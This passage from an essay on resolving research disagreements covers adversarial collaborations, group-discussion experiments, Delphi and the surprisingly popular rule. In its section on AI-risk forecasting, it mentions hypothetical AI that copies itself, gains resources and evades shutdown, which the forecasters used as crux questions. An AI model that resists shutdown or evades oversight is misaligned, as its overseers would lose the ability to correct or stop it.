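5. They publish one paper. Where they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, with a length limit. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

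Opposed researchers can avoid a lot of wasted effort by first identifying what kind of disagreement they have. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An experiment can help resolve disagreements about facts and causes, but not if the two sides mean different things by "catastrophe".

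Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman wrote the protocol after their own collaboration, which Mellers arbitrated. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought some had misread "and", which can join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the error would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and are" feminists. Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

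Separate groups of students estimated each number, so the error shows when the average for either combined phrase is clearly higher than the average for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Phrase with "and" | Phrase with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also estimate one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. Students estimate nothing else | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Students also rank and estimate five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

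The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig proposed the second, in which his phrase eliminated the error, a result Kahneman called "a complete surprise". Kahneman proposed the third, and the error came back. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always rely on the stereotype. They still explained the results differently. But if they had worked separately, Kahneman could have stopped after the first experiment and Hertwig after the second, each with a result that seemed to prove him right.

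The three presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Edwin Locke had already run a similar project with two antagonists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### When each side is right about different cases

Kahneman later spent several years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition much more than he did. Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make excellent decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals. They expected to disagree about much, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must have regularities that make it predictable, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them. They also agreed that the expert's confidence is not a reliable guide.

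They worked out which cases each of them had been generalising from, without running a new experiment. They also acknowledged that others had anticipated many of their conclusions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus on the point that had been emerging since the 1990s. The collaboration may therefore have mainly recorded an agreement that was already forming.

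Since forecasts of human extinction get no feedback, neither a safety researcher's intuition about it nor a superforecaster's meets the second condition.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger collaboration, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network of brain areas broadcasts information about it widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain.

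Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with scanners or, for 34 people, with electrodes inside the skull, and analysed the data.

| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
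|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex must | The back holds the most, and adding the front doesn't help | Both held its category, but the front mostly lacked its orientation |
| What happens while the image is in view? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | Activity at the back lasted, and the second burst was generally missing |
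| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that recognise categories | Areas within the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front did with early visual areas, but areas within the back did not stay synchronised |

The results challenged both theories. The consortium declined to name a winner, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on the outcome, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. The paper argues that these supporters can't attribute the missing second burst to insensitive equipment, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared.

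It is harder to say whether the experiment tested either theory. Each has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where in the brain it operates, and the experiment tested only the proposed location. Ferrante and colleagues accept that theorists could revise the location and keep the core. The consortium had also agreed beforehand that the first prediction was not critical for integrated information theory. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that in 2023, the year the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and objected that the predictions had little to do with its core ideas.

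The objection has some merit, but the theory's supporters had accepted those predictions in advance. A failed prediction therefore counts against what they believed about the brain, even if it doesn't refute the mathematics. The two camps are also still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include prominent supporters of the theories.

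### Concerned and sceptical forecasters of AI risk

Neither side moved the other much in the 2022 persuasion tournament, and some readers suspected that the participants hadn't understood each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, whom it supported much more closely than the tournament's participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

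The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The institute began its search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project.

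The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

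| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% | 31 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | 80 |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six members lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

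Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, and that the concerned group considered alignment unsolved and thought competition would make AI companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. Three of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

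### How the institute found and scored cruxes

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that could happen by 2030. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four of them into questions that participants spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the existential risk would be if it happened, and the institute calculated the risk if it didn't.

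A good crux has to be both reasonably likely and important. The institute's score, the value of information, measures how much uncertainty a person can expect to lose by learning the answer. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The value of a crux is the person's present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they expect to have afterwards. In one of the institute's examples, Alice puts the existential risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.2173 now and will be

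0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128

on average. The crux is worth 0.0045, or 2% of the uncertainty she started with. That made it a relatively strong crux by the project's standards. Even the best crux for each individual typically removed only about 5% of the uncertainty for concerned participants and 10% for sceptics.

The table shows some of the groups' median answers. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

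| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
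| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

A second score measures how much a crux should narrow the gap between two people. The first event in the table did best. The institute illustrates it with Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so the gap will grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to about 19. The pair's combined estimate of the chance that evaluators find them is 22%, so the expected gap is

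0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points.

The best crux in the project would therefore close about one point, or roughly 5%, of the gap. For this pair, all the narrowing would come from Yael worrying less if nothing alarming turned up. The institute didn't ask what people would conclude if several cruxes came true together, so nobody can add up the scores to find how much all 33 would explain.

Each group's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if leading alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible if those peers respond to evidence independently.

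In 2023, neither group thought that AI's progress in mathematics would reveal much about existential risk. AI has since begun solving famous open problems, but sceptics who remain unpersuaded aren't necessarily changing what they count as evidence.

### What the two groups agreed on

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar answers about whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

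The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group put the chance of such harm before 2100 at 35%, and the sceptics at 7.6%. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high.

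The disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Participants also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. When they considered world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten thought it would be a sign of higher existential risk, eight lower risk, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

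### How well it corrects false consensus

Safety researchers who thought sceptics believed AI was harmless would have learned from this project that this was wrong. That corrects a second-order belief without requiring anyone to change their mind about AI. It is unclear how often this happened. Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants summarised the other side's views well during and after the project, but they give no comparable test from before it. They could have measured any initial misunderstanding by asking each group at the start to guess the other's answers. A concerned participant might have guessed, for example, that sceptics saw a 1% chance of severe harm over a thousand years, when the answer was 30%.

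Adversarial collaboration also does little to show how common a view is. Two opponents can understand each other perfectly and both be wrong about how many colleagues agree with them. The choice of representatives can make such misjudgments worse. An AI researcher who put the risk at 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, would have fitted neither of the institute's groups, so a reader could easily conclude that the field consists of two distant camps. The Cogitate study likewise tested two theories, while a 2022 review that PsyPost mentions listed 22. Organisers also look for people who cooperate well with opponents, and such people may be unusually fair-minded.

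The work involved limits how many people can take part. If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants in the AI project spent a total of about 1,200 hours on it, and staff moderated about 35 calls. The Cogitate paper has 41 authors. A dispute that a questionnaire can settle takes less work. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) used data from 6,181 people to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence. AI may also take over some of the work, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using it in a dispute between psychologists in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. A community without the resources for any of this could still have opponents check each other's summaries, which is the first step and takes an afternoon.

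The method is weakest on questions that nobody can test soon, partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so they will expect little change in their estimate from any crux they think is likely. The forecasts are still useful as a record. At the end of 2030, anyone can check whether evaluators have found AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, and then ask Yael and Blake whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

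## Experiments on bringing dissent into group discussion

Most research groups can't spare 1,200 hours to settle a disagreement, so they usually discuss it in a meeting and then decide. Psychologists have studied since the 1980s how such discussions go wrong and whether including a critic helps. Their experiments mostly measured the quality of a group's decisions or ideas. A procedure could improve those and still leave members mistaken about what their colleagues think.

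### Why discussion can leave evidence unused

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups, every member read all the facts about every candidate. In others, the researchers divided the facts among the members, so that the group as a whole had all of them but each member saw a misleading selection.

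| | A: good / bad points | B: good / bad points | C: good / bad points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the whole group | 8 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Known to each member | 2 / 4 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The group's combined facts favour A, but no member can tell this from their own share. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The students knew their colleagues might have facts they lacked, so they had a reason to ask.

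When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 24% when the facts were scattered as in the table. Stasser and Titus also gave two members facts that favoured B and the other two members facts that favoured C, hoping that the conflict would lead them to share more of what they knew. Only 12% of those groups chose A, though the difference from 24% could be due to chance.

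Discussion strengthened the misleading first impression. In the groups whose facts all favoured B, 61% of members preferred B beforehand and 75% did afterwards. A member who assumed that most of the others preferred B was right, so the problem was missing evidence rather than false consensus.

Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. In a group of four, a fact everyone knows has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact only one member knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already favour. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, they also don't allow for repetition, so they give familiar facts even more weight. This error is similar to counting dependent opinions as independent evidence.

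Later studies have repeated the basic result, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* recounts its finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same meta-analysis that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of private facts it brought up, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion it spent on private facts. So it seems to matter more that each private fact comes up at all than that the group dwells on it.

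Sharing all the facts may still not be enough for people to find the best option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Hardly anyone who had started with a misleading selection of facts found the best option. Apparently they had already formed a preference that influenced how they judged the new facts.

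In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option, even though their members had the same goals and a financial reason to get the answer right. The paper attributes this mostly to memory. Group members could correct a colleague who misremembered a fact that everyone had read, but not one who misremembered a fact that nobody else had seen. Stasser and Titus also took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion began, so forgetting may account for some of their result too.

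In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When the clues were scattered among members, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended to just add up their opinions. A tight-knit research group may therefore be good at sharing private knowledge, but its members may not have much of it because they have all read the same papers.

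### When members really disagree

Stasser and Titus had handed out conflicting facts and hoped that conflicting preferences would follow. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues instead asked people for their preferences first and then used them to form the groups. Each group of three had to choose one of four pilots for an airline.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
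|---|---|
| Everyone had read everything | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All three favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Everyone in the groups behind the 26% figure started out wrong, but disagreement still helped, apparently by making people talk more. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes on the problem and mentioned 71% of the facts, while unanimous groups spent 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences, found that they matched and chose its pilot without mentioning any facts.

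When one member favoured the best pilot, groups chose him more often than the 33% expected from following a member at random, so the discussion helped. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would favour the best pilot, and people who picked him despite seeing a misleading selection of the information may also have been better at arguing. One dissenter against two colleagues helped about as much as a three-way split.

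This experiment tested decision quality directly, and it's probably the best evidence that disagreement improves decisions. It also shows that the improvement can be limited, since about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without anyone favouring the right answer still got it wrong.

### Appointing a critic

A group whose members all agree can't produce sincere disagreement on demand, so many organisations appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against the majority. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In the related technique of dialectical inquiry, the critic also offers a rival proposal, and the group debates the two.

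Charles Schwenk reviewed experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it as finding that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. But it matters what the researchers compared the critic with. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that both techniques had done better than "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", which roughly means that people received expert advice that nobody challenged. An ordinary discussion, in which anyone may object, is harder to improve on.

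The few comparisons with ordinary discussion have had mixed results. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon in which groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but reported more personal friction. In a 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, each of a group's three members had to argue for one candidate and against the other two. These groups brought up more private facts than free-discussion groups but chose no better.

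It's hard to say whether a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but they took longer. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence.

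### Sincere and assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low sum. The messages they received from other group members were pre-written. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum because that was her opinion. In others, she made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

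Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their own position. Nemeth concludes that the second group were convincing themselves they had been right all along. However, the comparison she reports is with sincere dissent. Evidence that a devil's advocate hardens the majority would need to show more one-sided thinking than in groups with no critic.

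In a second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Some groups didn't know what the advocate thought, some knew that she agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed what she was arguing. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. They produced more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter, who made the same arguments without being asked to, than after hearing any of the advocates. It made no difference what the advocate believed.

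Nemeth's explanation is that you can't argue with someone who is pretending, a point she repeats in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Nothing you say will change the mind of a person playing a part, and you can attribute her objections to the assignment. A sincere dissenter also risks her colleagues' displeasure, which suggests she has a reason for speaking up.

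The "sincere" dissenters in these experiments were also following a script, and their effect depended on participants believing they were sincere. People who have shared an office for three years are harder to fool like this than strangers at separate computers.

Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The outcomes also differed, since Schwenk's review was about the quality of judgments, while Nemeth measured people's thoughts and the number and quality of their ideas. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better.

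### The premortem

Gary Klein, who worked with Kahneman on expert intuition, developed a technique that asks everyone to be the critic. A group holds a premortem when it has a plan and is about to carry it out. It usually goes like this:

1. The leader tells everyone to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly.
2. Each person writes down reasons why it failed.
3. The members read out their reasons, and someone records them all.
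4. The group looks for ways to change the plan so that it avoids the most serious problems.

The exercise is attractive because nobody has to say the plan is bad. Everyone assumes it has failed, and a member who thinks of a good reason for the failure is doing the exercise well.

The premortem draws on work by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. They argued that people explain an event more thoroughly when they treat it as certain, though a thorough explanation can still be wrong. Klein and two colleagues later studied how premortems affect people's confidence in a plan, but confidence can fall without the plan improving.

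Nicholson and colleagues came closer to testing decision quality. They used a similar exercise in a hiring task with a hidden profile. Groups imagined that their choice of candidate had turned out badly, listed possible reasons and considered how to address them. The exercise improved both information sharing and the final decisions. But in a hidden profile, someone in the group always has the missing fact. A premortem may not reveal why a research programme will fail if nobody has thought of the reason.

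Consultants recommend premortems with fewer reservations. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, for example, includes ten-minute ones among the habits that "surface risks early". They may well do so, but none of the studies above establishes that ten minutes is enough or that the risks people list are the ones that later matter.

A premortem could also lead members to underestimate support for the plan if they take the list of reasons for failure as a sign of how their colleagues feel. Ten people who each supply three reasons will produce a list of up to 30, even if all ten strongly support the plan.

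### What a small group can copy

These experiments measured decisions, ideas, thoughts or confidence, not whether dissent made people more accurate about how many colleagues agreed with them. They therefore provide no direct evidence that dissent corrects false consensus. A group could test this itself with a short metasurvey before and after a discussion.

Group members should discuss the facts before they reveal their first answers. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved a hidden profile (a problem that can be solved only by combining facts held by different members) 40% of the time, while groups that began with preferences did so 7% of the time. A quick show of hands at the start of a meeting shows everyone what their colleagues think, but it may spoil the discussion that follows. An anonymous poll before the meeting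 would avoid this if the results were held back until members had shared their facts.

Some other features are easy to borrow. Members can bring their notes, so that the private facts don't depend on anyone's memory. They can also say at the start who knows what, and rank all the options instead of naming a favourite. Both of these last two practices improved information exchange and decisions in the studies that Nicholson and colleagues review. Groups with a norm of critical thinking also did better than groups with a norm of consensus.

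Structuring the discussion seems to help more generally. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that members shared more information when the discussion was structured and when the task had a demonstrably correct answer. According to The Psychologist, groups also gained more from sharing private information when the discussion was highly structured. Many research questions don't have a demonstrable answer yet, but a group can choose a narrower question that does, such as whether a particular experiment would distinguish two hypotheses.

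Nemeth's results suggest looking for someone who already disagrees before appointing someone to pretend to disagree. A real dissenter may have to come from outside the group. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens believed what he argued, though the Church rejected it.

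Dissent is still unpleasant. In a 2014 study by Mojzisch and colleagues, people thought better of a partner who mentioned facts that supported their own preference, and they also rated themselves as more competent. That approval then led to more discussion of supporting facts. In a small field, a colleague who thinks less of a dissenter may later review her grant application. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement can also disappear quickly as conflict intensifies. Group members could share the burden by taking turns as the critic, but everyone would then know that the critic had been asked to disagree, and in Nemeth's second experiment that knowledge was enough to remove the benefit.

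## Private polling and publishing the real distribution of views

A group can find out what its members think by asking them in private and telling everyone the result. Nobody has to dissent aloud, and members who misjudged their colleagues' views can see by how much. Some methods also use the answers, or people's predictions of them, to better estimate the correct answer to the question. A method can succeed at showing what members think but fail to improve that estimate, or the reverse.

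### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts without a meeting. A typical version goes like this:

1. Each expert answers a question privately and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and a selection of anonymous reasons.
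3. Everyone answers again. Anyone still outside the middle range explains why.
4. The coordinator repeats the second and third steps until the answers settle, then takes the last median as the group's answer.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early application of the Delphi method in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American weapons production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody ever found out whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

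Convergence improves accuracy only if the people who know least move the most. Suppose five people estimate 90, 100, 110, 120 and 400, and the fifth then lowers their estimate to 150. The average falls from 164 to 114. This helps if the 400 was a wild guess, but hurts if that person was the only one who had checked the records.

Delphi usually improves accuracy on questions with known answers. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 2001 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and general knowledge questions, though, and these counts don't measure how large the improvements were.

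Seeing the reasons behind other people's views seems to matter. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times, and some saw other people's estimates but no arguments. Those students' answers converged and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a discussion and drops the search for consensus. Its name stands for its four steps:

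1. Investigate. Each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and members compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way.
3. Estimate. Everyone privately answers again.
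4. Aggregate. The coordinator averages the second answers, however much they differ.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and both improved in the second round. Every group used the protocol, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their estimates rather than from the discussion.

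Both methods also show panel members what their colleagues think, which should correct their beliefs about one another's views, even on questions nobody can score, such as the risk of extinction. For that purpose, the organisers should publish the first-round answers, which people gave before they could influence one another.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Delphi and IDEA use people's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also use each person's prediction of everyone else's answers. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

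The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it's a large and famous city, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

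Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. In the real one, 60% of people say yes. In a world where Philadelphia was the capital, 90% would. Imagine that respondents know both figures and start at even odds between the two worlds. Someone who leans towards yes counts that as evidence, puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and predicts a "yes" vote of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is

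0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73%,

but only 60% say yes. The predictions of the two camps differ by 12 points, so people can show a false consensus effect and still give the rule what it needs.

In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. It also helped art professionals recognise expensive works, which individuals tend to underprice because most art is cheap. A majority almost never called a work expensive, but under the rule about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify it as expensive.

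It helped much less on general knowledge questions, reducing errors by 14%, even though Prelec and colleagues had chosen the questions so that a majority would be wrong on about half of them. On most of these questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. When people have little idea what others will say, their predictions add little to a vote.

Forecasting is a harder test, because nobody already knows the answer. Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied the rule to a season of American football, using predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, which corrects a coding error, reports that the rule picked 170 of 256 winners, slightly fewer than the most common choice among media experts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests in *Does the “surprisingly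 popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* and compared the results with those of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

| What people predicted | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
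| 110 US elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 US elections | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen followers of the sport | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule beat a majority vote by one to three points among people who knew the subject, and FiveThirtyEight beat both every time. The result was reversed when knowledge was self-reported, with a majority vote beating the rule by 77.3% to 71.8% among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics.

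### Why the rule doesn't settle the scaling question

The survey of NLP researchers collected both votes and predictions of the vote, which is all the surprisingly popular rule needs. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough, but 17% did. "Disagree" got 83% of the vote against a predicted 53%, so it is both the most popular answer and the surprisingly popular one.

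This is poor evidence about scaling, because respondents probably didn't make their predictions the way the rule assumes. The rule assumes they know roughly how many colleagues would agree if scaling were enough and how many would if it weren't. They may instead have just guessed near 50% or been misled by prominent advocates. If the advocates' prominence alone had led everyone to predict 47%, the rule would have picked "disagree" whenever actual support was below that, whether or not scaling was enough.

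The rule is also limited by the evidence people have. Respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, and many had probably read the same papers. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, show that a more general method, based on people's probabilities and their guesses of the average probability, can find the truth under weaker assumptions. It did better than the surprisingly popular rule in their experiment on the prices of digital collectibles. But the method still needs most people's information to be roughly independent, and Chen and colleagues warn that it isn't suited to cases where everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources.

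The rule gives an even stranger result for the survey of philosophers. Respondents predicted that 67% of those who took a side would favour empiricism over rationalism, but only 56% did. Rationalism is therefore surprisingly popular, and under the rule the minority view about the sources of human knowledge would count as correct. Prelec told *Scientific American* ("Hive Mind") that minorities can be badly wrong, and that the method works where people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. It's hard to tell which philosophers know more about this question.

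### Paying for honest answers

The same comparison between votes and predictions can also reward honesty. Prelec proposed this in 2004 as the "Bayesian truth serum". Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each one. A respondent who chooses answer k gets a score of

log(xₖ ÷ gₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and α sets its weight.

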